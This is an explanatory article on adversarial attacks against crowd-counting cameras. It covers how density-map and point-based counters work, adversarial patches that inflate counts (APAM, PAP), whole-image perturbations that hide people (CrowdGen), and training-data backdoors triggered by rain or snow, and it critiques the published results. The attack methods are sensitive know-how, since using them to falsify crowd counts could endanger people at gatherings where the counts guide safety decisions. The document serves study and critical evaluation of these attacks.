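# Physical adversarial attacks on crowd-counting and surveillance cameras

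## How cameras count people, and how a count can be attacked

Crowd counting means estimating how many people appear in a photograph or video. A model that does this is called a crowd counter. Today it is usually a neural network, a program whose many numerical parameters developers adjust on example images until its estimates are close to the correct counts. The main reason for counting crowds is safety. In *Single-Image Crowd Counting via Multi-Column Convolutional Neural Network*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) introduce their counter by citing a New Year's Eve stampede in Shanghai that they say killed 35 people. In *HAJJv2-CrowdCount*, AlYabis, AlTuwaim and colleagues (2026) point out that counts at the Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, can inform decisions about when to open a gate, which way to send people and when to hold them back.

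A physical adversarial attack on a crowd counter tries to make it miscount by changing the scene in front of the camera. The attacker computes a pattern, gives it physical form and places it in the camera's view, without having to break into the camera or the network behind it. How far such a pattern can raise or lower the count depends a good deal on how the counter calculates a total from pixels.

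### Boxes, density maps and points

The most obvious way to count people is to find them one at a time. A person detector draws a box around each person, and the count is the number of boxes. In video, a tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame, so that each person keeps one identity and adds one to the total. This suits a doorway or a corridor, where the operator wants to know how many different people went past and there is usually some space between them. A single still photograph has no other frames to link, so Zhang and colleagues set tracking aside.

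Detectors that draw a box around each person also fail in dense crowds. As Lempitsky and Zisserman (2010) explain in *Learning To Count Objects in Images*, most detectors first compute a confidence value for every position in the image, then keep the peaks above a threshold and delete those that seem to duplicate a stronger neighbour. When objects overlap, their peaks merge. In one of their microscope images, a detector gave six clear peaks for a group of six cells, but for a group of ten the number of peaks was unclear. People in a packed square overlap in the same way, and for many of them only part of the head is visible.

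Lempitsky and Zisserman's model counts without separating one individual from the next. It estimates a density for each position in the image, and the densities in any region add up to the count for that region. For the two groups of cells, it gave 6.52 and 9.37, both wrong by a fraction but usable. In crowd counting, the resulting grid of values is called a density map, and its sum is the estimated number of people. Density maps had become the standard method by the time researchers turned to attacking crowd counters. *Harnessing Perceptual Adversarial Patches for Crowd Counting* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to their tolerance of occlusion and their stability in large crowds.

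Density maps are useful for training even when the operator wants only the total, because they show the network where the people are. Zhang and colleagues trained the same network once on density maps and once on totals alone. On their set of dense crowds, the average error was 110.2 people per image with the maps and 245.0 without them.

Point-based counters give each person a definite position, which a density map does not. The best-known is P2PNet, introduced by Song, Wang and colleagues (2021) in *Rethinking Counting and Localization in Crowds*. It outputs one coordinate and one confidence score per head and counts the points that score above 0.5. It starts with a fixed number of candidate points, typically four for each patch of eight by eight pixels. At that density, a photograph of 1,024 by 768 pixels has 49,152 candidates, nearly all of which the network has to reject. During training,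 an algorithm pairs each annotated head with exactly one candidate, because the network would learn to count too low if two heads could share a candidate and too high if two candidates could be matched to the same head. Song and colleagues recommend point-based counting when other software will then track individuals or look for unusual behaviour.

AlYabis and colleagues compared three counting models on 167 frames of Hajj video. One marks people with boxes, one marks them with points, and one outlines each person with a mask. None of the models was trained on Hajj footage. The table gives each model's average error per frame, in people.

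| People in the frame | Boxes (YOLO-World) | Masks (SAM3Count) | Points (APGCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 30.3 | 16.4 | 135.8 |
| 100 to 300 | 100.2 | 62.1 | 184.3 |
| 300 to 1,000 | 304.8 | 308.1 | 114.9 |
| About 1,700 (one video) | 1,699.1 | 1,698.1 | 391.7 |

In the last row, the detector found almost nobody. Over the other eight videos, its count tended to fall as the true crowd grew (a correlation of −0.64), because more people meant more occlusion. For three videos, the annotators had started from a detector's output and added the people it missed, which might make box counting look more accurate than it is, but these were not the densest videos, where the boxes failed. The test included no density-map counter, so it shows why the field moved away from boxes but not whether maps or points are better.

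Researchers disagree about whether density maps or points are better for counting. *DSGC-Net* (2025) criticises density maps for poor localisation and for weak results in sparse or uneven crowds, and points for missing people under heavy occlusion. Its own model combines the two. *DCA-MoE* (2026) still trains on density maps. *Gaussian Density Splatting Network* (Shang, Wang and Hong, 2026) criticises both methods, arguing that the density map's grid is too rigid and that a point has no extent. It replaces the grid with overlapping smooth blobs, each with a learned weight, and adds up the weights to get the count. The total is still a sum of small contributions, and most of what follows about density maps depends on that property.

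### From dots to a density map

People who prepare training images for crowd counters do not draw density maps. They put one dot on each head, which is quick and is how most of us would count a large group anyway. Software then turns the dots into a map. Over each dot it places a Gaussian, the bell-shaped bump familiar from statistics, scaled so that its total weight is exactly 1. If the heads are at positions x₁ to x_N, the map is

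F(x) = G₁(x − x₁) + G₂(x − x₂) + … + G_N(x − x_N),

and since each bump weighs 1, the whole map weighs N.

Designers can choose how wide to make the bumps. Zhang and colleagues noticed that in crowded scenes head size roughly increases with the distance to neighbouring heads, so they made each bump's width proportional to that distance. Li, Zhang and Chen did the same in *CSRNet* (2018), another widely used counter, setting the width to 0.3 times the average distance to the three nearest heads. Distant, tightly packed heads get narrow bumps and people in the foreground get broad ones, but every bump adds one person to the count.

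A toy grid shows the arithmetic. Take a bump so coarse that it covers nine cells, with 0.36 in the centre, 0.12 in each of the four cells beside it and 0.04 in each of the four corners, which makes 1.00. Put one head in cell B2 and another in D3, and add the values where the bumps overlap:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
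| 2 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The row totals add up to 2.00, the number of heads. Columns A to C add up to 1.20, which is all of the first person and a fifth of the second. A head in the top row would count as 0.80, because part of its bump would fall outside the picture. Lempitsky and Zisserman consider this an advantage, since a person half out of the frame should count as a fraction.

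During training, the network produces a map for each image, and the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared differences between that map and the one made from the dots. In use, the network produces a map from the image alone, and the software adds up the map's cells to get the count.

### Measuring the error

Suppose a counter processes three images that contain 100, 200 and 300 people, and outputs 140, 170 and 290. The errors are +40, −30 and −10. They add up to zero, and anyone who compared only the grand totals (600 in both cases) would think the counter perfect. The mean absolute error, or MAE, prevents this by dropping the signs before averaging:

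MAE = (40 + 30 + 10) / 3 = 26.7 people per image.

The root mean squared error, or RMSE, squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root:

RMSE = √((1,600 + 900 + 100) / 3) = √866.7 = 29.4.

Squaring gives large errors more weight, so an RMSE well above the MAE is a sign that the counts for a few images were far off. Much of the literature labels RMSE as "MSE". Zhang and colleagues did so although their formula includes a square root, and Song and colleagues kept the label. Zhang and colleagues report an MAE of 110.2 and an "MSE" of 173.2 on the same images, but a true mean squared error could not be smaller than 110.2 squared, about 12,100.

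Neither measure shows whether a counter reported too many people or too few. This is a drawback in a study of attacks, because MAE can rise when an attack adds phantom people, hides real ones, or does both. In the Hajj test, the mask-based counter found 54% of all the people in the eight main videos and the point-based counter output 214% of the true total, but an MAE table shows both errors as positive numbers. To show the direction, a study has to report the signed error or the raw counts.

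A counting error is also hard to interpret without knowing the size of the crowd. Most attack results come from ShanghaiTech, the dataset Zhang and colleagues published with their counter. It has 1,198 images and 330,165 annotated heads, split into two parts that differ considerably.

| | Part A | Part B |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Images from the internet | Busy streets in Shanghai |
| Images (training / test) | 482 (300 / 182) | 716 (400 / 316) |
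| People per image | 33 to 3,139 | 9 to 578 |
| Average per image | 501.4 | 123.6 |
| People annotated | 241,677 | 88,488 |

Song and colleagues report an MAE for P2PNet of 52.74 on Part A of ShanghaiTech and 6.25 on Part B, roughly a tenth and a twentieth of the average crowd in each. These are clean errors, measured when nobody is attacking. Both parts consist of still photographs, no two from the same viewpoint, so we cannot use results on ShanghaiTech to evaluate trackers. The pictures in Part A were also gathered from the web and are not much like those from a fixed camera above a station concourse.

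### Adversarial patches

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. In much of the research, the alteration is a faint change spread over the whole image, too slight for a person to notice. An adversarial patch is a pattern, optimised against a model, that changes the model's output when it appears in the image. Its designer limits the area it covers but not how conspicuous it is. This makes a patch far better suited to the physical world, because a camera may well fail to register a faint change in the pixels but will register a conspicuous object.

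Finding the pattern is an optimisation problem. Write x for the clean image, f for the crowd counter and D for the true density map. Let M be a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else, and δ the pattern. The attacked image is

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · δ,

that is, the pattern inside the patch and the untouched photograph around it. The attacker then chooses

δ to maximise ‖f(x′) − D‖²,

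the squared distance, summed over the cells, between the predicted map and the true one. Liu and colleagues state the problem in this form. It is training turned upside down. The developer held the images fixed and adjusted the parameters to reduce the error; the attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels of the patch to increase it, by the same calculus. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial Patch Analysis and Certified Defense against Crowd Counting*, use a variant in which the attacker picks a false density map in advance and searches for the pattern that brings the output closest to it.

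The formula for the greatest distance does not specify whether an attack should raise or lower the reported count. An undercount attack can add at most 500 to a perfect counter's error on an image of 500 people, because the count cannot fall below zero. An overcount attack has no such limit on a density map. Very large errors in the literature are therefore likely to be overcounts, and should not be read as a measure of how easily an attack can hide people from the count.

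The effect of a small change also depends on the type of counter. In the toy grid above, a pattern that added 0.10 to each of the twenty cells would double the count from two to four, although no cell gained as much as a third of a head's peak value. A point-based counter ignores small changes until one moves a candidate's score across the threshold, which changes the total by a whole person. A slight reduction in scores could therefore remove many people at once from a crowd scored just above 0.5, but would remove none from a crowd scored at 0.95.

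In the white-box case, the attacker knows the target model's parameters, which are needed to follow the slope of the error directly. In the black-box case, the attacker does not know them, which is more realistic when the camera system belongs to someone else. Some black-box methods send the target many trial images and study the outputs, but this is seldom practical with a camera on a public square. The alternative is to optimise the pattern against a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

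An attack may transfer from one counter to another because the two have features in common. Liu and colleagues observe that density-map counters differ in the sizes of head they handle well but respond to heads in the same places. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations with Cross-paradigm Transferability on Localized Crowd Counting*, Anisha, Wang and Chellappan (2026) point out that most of the counters they studied, including point-based ones, use one of three standard networks for their first stage of image processing. They measure transfer by dividing the MAE on the target by the MAE on the substitute, and treat a ratio of 1 as equal damage. But the target's MAE includes its error on clean images, so a counter that was already inaccurate will appear more vulnerable to the attack than it is.

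An attack can be tested digitally or physically. In a digital test, the experimenter changes pixels in the image file. In a physical test, a camera photographs a real object carrying the pattern, so the angle, distance and light affect how the pattern appears in the image. Wu and colleagues describe physical attacks as much harder, and success in a digital test does not show that an attack will work physically.

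### What is and is not an attack on a count

Reports on this subject tend to conflate several aims, including hiding a person and changing a crowd total. A pattern that stops a person detector from drawing a box around its wearer lowers a box count by one. That may be all an attacker wants at a quiet entrance, but in a crowd of 500 it changes the count by 0.2%, far less than the error of any counter discussed here without an attack. The pattern may even raise the count, because a tracker that loses someone halfway across the scene and then picks them up as a new person counts them twice. To change a crowd total, by contrast, one object can in principle alter the count of hundreds of people who know nothing about it, because a density-map counter adds up the whole image, including the object.

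Defeating face recognition does not affect crowd counting. A face-recognition system tries to identify people, and Wu and colleagues list it as a separate target of patch research. A crowd counter is trained on images in which a dot marks each head. It does not identify anyone, so it can still count a person whom face-recognition software fails to recognize.

Crowd counters also make errors when no one is attacking them. Liu and colleagues mention rain, snow and haze as causes, along with leaves and birds, which can resemble a crowd of small heads. In the Hajj test, the point-based counter reported more than twice the actual number of people without any attack. A very wrong count is therefore not in itself evidence of an attack, and an attack result is hard to interpret without the clean error, which is the same model's error on the same images before the attack. Clean error can vary a great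 deal, even for one model on one collection. On UCF-QNRF, a collection of 1,535 high-resolution photographs with an average of 815 people each, Song and colleagues reported a clean error of 85 for P2PNet. Anisha and colleagues reported 325, but they ran all their experiments at 512 by 512 pixels. The loss of resolution may explain much of the gap, though differences in training could also contribute.

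## Computer experiments on crowd-counting models

In digital tests, printing, distance and lighting don't weaken the pattern, so the results are a generous estimate of what it could do on a real poster. Four studies tested sixteen crowd-counting models between them, on hundreds of images. Two paste a patch into the image, one alters the whole image, and one tampers with the model's training images.

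### Aiming for ten times the crowd

Wu and colleagues call their attack APAM, short for Adversarial Patch Attack with Momentum. To make the target, a false density map, the attacker multiplies every value of the true map by ten. The search starts from random noise, which the attacker's software rotates and rescales before pasting it into the picture. The software then runs the counter, works out how each pixel of the patch would have to change for the output to move towards the target, changes the pixels a little, and repeats. "Momentum" means that it follows a running total of the slopes so far, and not the latest slope alone:

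gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + (latest slope, scaled to length 1),

where μ sets how slowly the older slopes fade. This makes the search less likely to get stuck in a small dip when there is a deeper valley beyond it. A further term in the objective penalises abrupt jumps between neighbouring values, which keeps the patch smooth.

Wu and colleagues tested five density-map counters on Part A of ShanghaiTech, the web photographs that average 501 people each. The counters were CSRNet; CAN, which uses the context around each region; DA-Net, which combines several scales; and MCNN and CMTL, which process the picture in parallel columns. Zhang and colleagues published MCNN with the dataset. The table gives the MAE in people per image. The last column comes from a second test, in which the attacker designed the patch on substitute models.

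| Counter | No patch | White-box, 20×20 pixels | White-box, 81×81 | White-box, 163×163 | Patch from substitutes, 81×81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRNet | 68.2 | 112.6 | 312.5 | 463.5 | 270.9 |
| CAN | 62.3 | 303.3 | 386.5 | 410.2 | 320.5 |
| DA-Net | 71.6 | 102.4 | 147.0 | 250.5 | 114.0 |
| MCNN | 110.2 | 229.5 | 317.7 | 432.1 | 151.1 |
| CMTL | 101.3 | 185.4 | 312.7 | 402.5 | 136.6 |

The smallest patch covers about 0.07% of the picture, and it multiplied CAN's error by almost five. The attack still fell far short of its target, which guides the search for a patch. The target was ten times the true count, which would mean an error of nine times the crowd, or roughly 4,500 people on pictures like these. CSRNet's error with the 81×81 patch was 312. When Wu and colleagues raised the target from five to a hundred times the true count, CSRNet's error rose only from 372 to 533.

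Wu and colleagues describe the second test as black-box. To make a patch that works on unfamiliar counters, they average the objective over three substitutes, CSRNet, CAN and DA-Net. These three are also among the targets, so three of the five results come from models whose parameters were used to design the patch. On the other two, MCNN and CMTL, the patch raised the error from 110 to 151 and from 101 to 137, in each case less than a fifth of the rise in the white-box test.

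The paper reports that DA-Net, MCNN and CMTL stood up fairly well to small patches in this test. It suggests that designing a patch against several models in effect retrains them and makes them stronger. This cannot be right, because the search changes only the patch's pixels, not the counters' parameters. It seems more likely that MCNN and CMTL did well because the attacker never used them, and DA-Net because it was already the hardest of the five to attack when the attacker knew everything about it.

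### Dropping the target

Liu and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to APAM's target, which is the true density map multiplied by ten. The target is therefore zero wherever the true map is empty, even if the patch is there. They also argue that fitting exact values ties the patch too closely to one model. Their own attack, PAP (Perceptual Adversarial Patch), maximizes the sum of the predicted density map instead of fitting a target, and adds two refinements meant to help the patch transfer to other counters.

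The first refinement is a weight for each cell of the map. If D is the true density and f(x′) the counter's output on the attacked picture, then

W = 1 / (1 + e^−(D − f(x′))),

and the attacker maximises the sum of W · f(x′) over all cells. A cell that the counter gets right has a weight of 0.5. If a cell should hold 0.36 of a person and the counter reports nothing there, the weight is 0.59; if the counter reports three phantom people in an empty cell, it is 0.05. A patch designed on one counter would normally exploit the head sizes which that counter handles well, and extra weight on the heads it misses should produce a patch that also works on counters with other preferences.

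The second refinement uses what the researchers call attention. For each position in one of the network's inner layers, they calculate how much a slightly stronger signal there would raise the total count, multiply that by the signal already present, and keep the positive results. This gives a heat map of the places on which the count depends. On ordinary pictures, the hot spots lie over people's heads, whichever model does the counting. PAP adds the sum of the heat map, with a small weight, to the quantity that the attacker maximises, so that the count comes to depend heavily on the patch.

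Liu and colleagues tested how much these refinements contribute by removing them one at a time from a patch designed on CSRNet. Maximising the sum alone, without weights or attention, produced between 78% and 96% of the full method's extra error on MCNN, CAN, BL and DM-Count. (BL and DM-Count are two later density-map counters that differ from CSRNet mainly in their training.) Liu and colleagues write that the weights play a key role, but on DM-Count the weights raised the error only from 239.4 to 240.3. They had a larger effect in some other pairings, such as a patch designed on CAN and tested on BL, where they raised the error from 309 to 409. Overall, though, most of PAP's strength seems to come from giving up the fixed target.

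PAP was much stronger than APAM. With an 81×81-pixel patch in the white-box setting, APAM raised BL's error to 138 and DM-Count's to 113, while PAP raised them to 1,091 and 751. Liu and colleagues used a single patch for all the pictures, at random positions and angles, which is closer to what a real attacker could do than making a new patch for every photograph. They give the patch's area as 0.83% of the picture, while Wu and colleagues give 1.25% for a patch of the same size. The two teams must have assumed different picture sizes, since 0.83% fits a picture of 1,024 by 768 pixels and 1.25% fits one with two thirds of that area.

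### Which counters share a weakness

The next table shows how well PAP patches transfer between counters. Each row is a patch designed on one counter, and each column is the counter it was tested on. The entries are MAE on Part A, rounded to whole people, and the diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the white-box results.

| Patch designed on | MCNN | CSRNet | CAN | BL | DM-Count | SASNet |
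|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no patch) | 108 | 67 | 60 | 62 | 58 | 53 |
| MCNN | 909 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 62 | 54 |
| CSRNet | 147 | 568 | 213 | 388 | 249 | 56 |
| CAN | 148 | 321 | 513 | 413 | 219 | 56 |
| BL | 119 | 80 | 73 | 1,091 | 520 | 55 |
| DM-Count | 116 | 88 | 83 | 748 | 751 | 57 |
| SASNet | 113 | 70 | 63 | 70 | 75 | 200 |

How well a patch transfers depends on both the counter it was designed on and the counter it is used against, so an attacker who didn't know the target couldn't rely on a single patch. A patch designed on DM-Count did about as much damage to BL as to DM-Count. Transfer can also be strong in one direction and weak in the other. CSRNet's patch raised BL's error to 388, but BL's patch raised CSRNet's only from 67 to 80. Liu and colleagues also tried six other methods designed for transfer. PAP did better than all of them on five counters. No method worked on SASNet,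 where one of the six beat PAP by less than two people.

SASNet (Scale-Adaptive Selection Network) was notably resistant to patches designed on other counters, but not to patches designed on SASNet itself. Its error was 52.8 without a patch and at most 56.5 with a patch from another counter, or 73 when the patch had four times the area. A patch designed on SASNet raised its error to 200, and the larger version raised it to 1,802.

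Liu and colleagues suggest that patches transfer poorly between counters with several columns, such as MCNN and SASNet, and counters with one, because the redundant information in several columns might block them. Their own figures only partly support this. MCNN's patch had no more effect on SASNet than patches designed on other networks, although both have several columns. Patches also transferred between the two groups on Part B, the Shanghai street scenes, where one designed on SASNet raised CSRNet's error from 9 to 177 and CAN's from 8 to 115, and one designed on CSRNet raised MCNN's from 28 to 163. SASNet's own error on Part B never rose above 7.2 under a patch designed on another network, against 6.4 without a patch. The number of columns does not explain why SASNet's patch transfers to other counters while theirs hardly affect SASNet. For each region, SASNet chooses the level of the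 network that suits the size of the heads there. This choice may discard the signal from a patch designed on another network, but Liu and colleagues leave the analysis to future work.

Liu and colleagues report errors of 106 to 110 for SASNet with a patch of 40×40 pixels, a quarter of the usual area, whichever counting model the patch was designed on. These figures are anomalous because a smaller patch should not do twice the damage of a larger one, and the patch designed on SASNet should not be the least harmful of the six. A difference in how the team ran this test is a more plausible explanation than a weakness in SASNet that disappears as the patch grows.

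A real attacker would probably not have the target's training pictures either. To simulate this, Liu and colleagues designed a patch using a CSRNet trained on street scenes and tested it on counters trained on the web photographs, and also did the reverse. They describe the loss of strength as slight. For every counter except SASNet, the patch caused between half and nine tenths as much extra error as one designed with the target's training pictures. DM-Count's error on Part A, for example, was 156, compared with 249 when the attacker had those pictures.

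### Why it is easier to add people than to hide them

All the PAP results so far are overcounts. Liu and colleagues also designed patches to lower the count, by minimising the same quantities, but these had much less effect. An overcount patch designed on CSRNet raised that counter's error from 67.0 to 568.4, while an undercount patch with the same area and the same knowledge of the model raised it to 72.9. Undercount patches raised MCNN's error from 108.0 to 121.5, and no other counter's error rose by more than eight people in the white-box test.

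The main reason is that a patch can affect only part of the density map. A network calculates each cell of the map from a window of pixels around it, so a patch influences only the cells beneath it and those nearby. In a simple example, 500 people are spread evenly over a square divided into a ten-by-ten grid, with five people in each cell, and a counter gets the total exactly right. A patch then fills one cell and influences the eight around it.

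| | Nine cells in reach | The other 91 cells | Reported count | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 45 | 455 | 500 | 0 |
| Undercount patch, at its limit | 0 | 455 | 455 | 45 |
| Overcount patch, 60 people per cell | 540 | 455 | 995 | 495 |

The undercount patch can only lower the counts in the nine cells to zero. The overcount patch affects the same nine cells, but the density in them has no upper limit. A human would immediately see that sixty people in one cell is absurd, but the software adds it to the total like any other number. With a 163×163-pixel patch, Liu and colleagues raised BL's error to 5,213 people per image on pictures that hold about 500.

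This holds for counters that add up a density map. A point-based counter such as P2PNet has a fixed number of candidate points, about 410 of them in the area under an 81×81 patch, so the patch can add at most that many people unless it also influences candidates beyond its edge. That limit is still high, and it is an open question whether a patch could reach it, because Wu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues attacked only density-map counters.

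Undercounts are also harder to measure. Suppose that, without a patch, a counter reports 50 people too many in one picture and 50 too few in another, for an MAE of 50. If an undercount patch then removes 40 people from each count, the errors become +10 and −90, and the MAE is still 50, although the patch has hidden 80 people. MAE properly reflects an attack only when the attack is larger than the counter's ordinary errors. The rise of 5.9 in CSRNet's error is therefore only a lower limit on the average change in the count, which could be several times greater.

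MAE also doesn't show whether a count is too high or too low, so some of these patches may have raised the count. In the undercount experiments, the largest rise in error came from a patch designed on CAN, which raised BL's error from 62 to 99. The patch designed on BL itself raised it only to 65. Liu and colleagues treat the CAN patch as an unusually successful undercount, but it may have raised BL's count instead. CAN's overcount patch also worked very well on BL, and a patch that lowers the count on one model might raise it on another. Wu and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they printed a patch meant to multiply the count by ten, and two of the five counters reported almost nobody. The evidence for the overcounts is better because Liu and colleagues calculated the signed change in each picture's count. For almost all the counters, the patch added more than 100 people in 80% of the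 pictures.

### Hiding a crowd by altering the whole picture

An attack can overcome limited reach by altering the whole picture. Anisha and colleagues do this with an attack called CrowdGen. They train a second network, the generator, to produce a faint pattern that is added across a photograph. Once trained, the generator needs only one pass per picture, with no new search. CrowdGen works on image files, and the researchers leave physical attacks to future work. To use it on a live camera, an attacker would need access to the pictures between the lens and the counting model, which is a different kind of attack from putting up a poster.

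CrowdGen is designed to make crowd counters undercount. If the substitute model is point-based, the generator learns to push the scores of the most confident points below the threshold. During training, the researchers reduce the score at which a point counts as confident from 0.5 towards 0.3, so that the generator keeps lowering scores after the first points have dropped out. If the substitute produces a density map, the generator learns to flatten its peaks, both in absolute height and relative to their surroundings. Other terms in the objective favour small, smooth changes without fine grain in the regions on which the count depends. Anisha and colleagues expect those regions to be similar across counters, because many counters share the same first stage.

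They tested this on four density-map counters and three point-based ones. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) on Part A of ShanghaiTech for changes designed on SASNet, a density-map counter, and for changes designed on P2PNet, a point-based one.

| Counter | Type | No attack | Designed on SASNet | Designed on P2PNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASNet | density map | 37.0 | 300.8 | 281.0 |
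| FIDTM | density map | 28.1 | 338.7 | 268.9 |
| HMoDE | density map | 74.8 | 249.6 | 189.8 |
| Gramformer | density map | 29.9 | 257.5 | 221.1 |
| P2PNet | points | 46.1 | 420.2 | 316.6 |
| PET | points | 70.2 | 364.6 | 255.6 |
| APGCC | points | 56.6 | 398.0 | 224.7 |

SASNet resisted every patch designed on other models but fails against this attack like the rest, so it was resistant to small patches, not to transferred attacks in general. The attack also transfers between the two types of counter in both directions. In a separate comparison, FIDTM missed 50% of the people with changes designed on SASNet and 48% with changes designed on P2PNet. The share was about 60% in pictures of more than 1,000 people and about 20% in pictures of fewer than 100.

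Point-based counters may fail almost completely. On UCF-QNRF, which averages 815 people per picture, P2PNet's error was between 820 and 833 whenever the changes came from one of the other six counters. A counter that always reported zero people would have an average error of about 815, so the result is consistent with nearly all of P2PNet's scores falling below the threshold together. This also casts doubt on what Anisha and colleagues call super-transferability, where an attack damages the target more than the model it was designed on. Their highest ratio, 1.69 from HMoDE to P2PNet on Part A, is an error of 421 divided by one of 249. If P2PNet missed almost everyone and HMoDE did not, the ratio reflects how the two counters fail and is weak evidence of how well the attack transfers.

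### Is the change invisible?

In the abstract for CVPR 2026, the computer-vision conference that published the work, Anisha and colleagues describe the alterations as "imperceptible to the human eye". They set a limit of 8/255, meaning that no colour value may change by more than 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. They measure visibility by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels:

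PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / average squared change),

so a higher figure means a smaller change. If no value moves by more than 8, the average squared change cannot exceed 64, and the PSNR cannot be lower than

10 · log₁₀(65,025 / 64) = 30.1 dB.

Anisha and colleagues report a PSNR of 19.25 dB for the changes designed on SASNet. That corresponds to an average squared change of about 773, or a typical change of 28 steps, which is three and a half times the stated maximum. The PSNR and the stated maximum therefore cannot both be correct for the same pictures. If the PSNR is right, the attack was much stronger than the limit allows, and a change of that size is normally easy to see on a plain wall or a patch of sky.

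The researchers do not explain the gap. Rival attacks in the same comparison have the same problem. Four of them, at the same stated limit, score within 0.02 dB of one another, at about 20.6 dB overall, and all four drop from about 23.7 dB in sparse scenes to 17.4 dB in dense ones. Different attacks are unlikely to score so similarly by chance, so some shared step, such as resizing the pictures or converting their colour values, probably affected the scores far more than the attacks did. But that step cannot explain CrowdGen's own score, which stays near 19 dB whatever the size of the crowd and is better than the other four's 17.4 dB in dense scenes.

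The strength of the attack also seems to vary between tables. In the comparison on FIDTM, changes designed on SASNet produced an error of 259.8, while the transfer results give 338.7 for the same pair of counters. When Anisha and colleagues tested the parts of their objective separately, the complete version hid 61% of the people at 17.5 dB, a typical change of 34 steps. The larger errors may well come from stronger alterations of this kind. Even so, CrowdGen's effect does not come only from degrading the pictures, because the four rival methods altered them by a broadly similar amount and raised FIDTM's error only to between 69 and 78. The claim that nobody would notice the changes is unsupported, and the researchers report no test with human viewers.

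PSNR is a poor guide to what people notice because it averages over the whole picture. PAP scores 22.5 dB in the same comparison, better than CrowdGen, although a patch is a conspicuous square of coloured noise. PAP also hardly affects FIDTM, whose error rises from 28.1 to 32.7, which seems hard to reconcile with the hundreds of phantom people that Liu and colleagues produced. Anisha and colleagues do not state which counter they designed the patch on, or whether they meant it to raise or lower the count. The share of people missed rises from 4.3% to 5.8%, which may mean it was an undercount patch, but only if they calculated that share from signed errors. An undercount patch that adds about five people to the error would closely match Liu and colleagues' own results.

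An overcount patch might also do badly against FIDTM, for a different reason. Anisha and colleagues write that, with the density-map counters in their study, further software picks out individual positions from the map and counts them. A patch that adds fifty people's worth of density at one spot would then add only one person to the count. Either way, the comparison is between a patch covering a few per cent of the picture and an attack that alters every pixel, and it does not show that PAP is a weak attack on the counters it was designed for.

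### Backdoors planted during training

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Crowd Counting*, studied an attack that changes the counter itself, unlike the attacks described so far. The attacker alters a small share of the training pictures and their labels while the collection is being assembled. This can go unnoticed because large collections often come from outside suppliers and thousands of head positions are tedious to check. A counter trained on the collection in the ordinary way then works normally until a trigger chosen by the attacker appears in the picture.

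To poison a picture, the attacker blends it at 70% strength with the trigger, a full-size image of rain, snow or light, at 30%, and falsifies its density map by a chosen factor. In DMBA−, the version of the Density Manipulation Backdoor Attack that makes the counter report too few people, the attacker deletes dots at random. With a factor of 0.2, a picture with 500 labelled heads keeps 100 of them. DMBA+ makes the counter report too many people. For factors between one and two, the attacker adds false dots close to real heads. For larger factors, the attacker multiplies the map, so that each head counts as two or three people. The counter learns from these examples to give a different total for the same crowd when the trigger is present.

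Sun and colleagues measured success as the reported count divided by the true count, averaged over the test pictures. The table shows the results on Part B of ShanghaiTech, with rain as the trigger and 40 of the 400 training pictures (10%) poisoned. SFANet and KDMG are also density-map counters.

| Attacker's factor | CSRNet | BL | CAN | SFANet | KDMG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest training, rain added at test) | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
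| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.77 | 1.75 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 2.54 | 2.56 | 3.05 | 3.03 | 2.48 |

For a street with 124 people, the average for this collection, the poisoned CSRNet would report about 30 with the first factor and about 315 with the last. On pictures without the trigger, its counts stayed within 2% of the true count on average. With a factor of 0.2, poisoning 20 pictures instead of 40 still brought the ratio down to 0.33, and poisoning 80 lowered it only to 0.22. The attack also worked on Part A and on a set of vehicle pictures, though less precisely on the vehicles.

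The first row is a necessary control, and it weakens one of the claims. Artificial rain changes the counts of a model trained without a backdoor by up to 25%. In the rain, CSRNet reported 1.25 times the true crowd with no backdoor and 1.13 times with a backdoor meant to produce 1.2. The effect of a small factor therefore can't be distinguished from that of bad weather, which makes it a poor demonstration but might suit an attacker. When Sun and colleagues added rain to the training pictures but left the labels correct, CSRNet's ratio in the rain was 1.05, so the false labels create the backdoor.

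The evidence that the poisoned counter otherwise behaves normally is also weaker than it looks. A ratio near 1 can hide large errors, because overcounts and undercounts can cancel out. In one experiment on Part A, Sun and colleagues report an MAE of 92.4 for a poisoned CSRNet on clean pictures. Liu and colleagues measured 67 for an unpoisoned CSRNet, and Wu and colleagues measured 68. Differences in training could explain part of the gap, but a developer who compared the counter with published results might well suspect a problem.

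Unlike patches, backdoors generally lower a count more easily than they raise it. With a factor of 0.2, meant to cut the count by 80%, CSRNet's count fell by 76%. With a factor of 2, meant to raise the count by 100%, it rose by 77%. Sun and colleagues also concluded that low counts were generally easier to produce than high ones, and they suspect that a sparse map is simpler to learn than a dense one full of overlapping heads. The trigger covers the whole picture, as CrowdGen's changes do, so it avoids the limited reach that makes undercounting harder for a patch.

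Larger triggers worked better than small ones, and full-size triggers worked best. Small square triggers, which work well against software that sorts pictures into categories, left the predicted maps almost unchanged because they disturbed the density only in the area around them. Rain and snow worked better than the light effect. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the many scattered specks in rain and snow, which interfere with the heads all over the picture.

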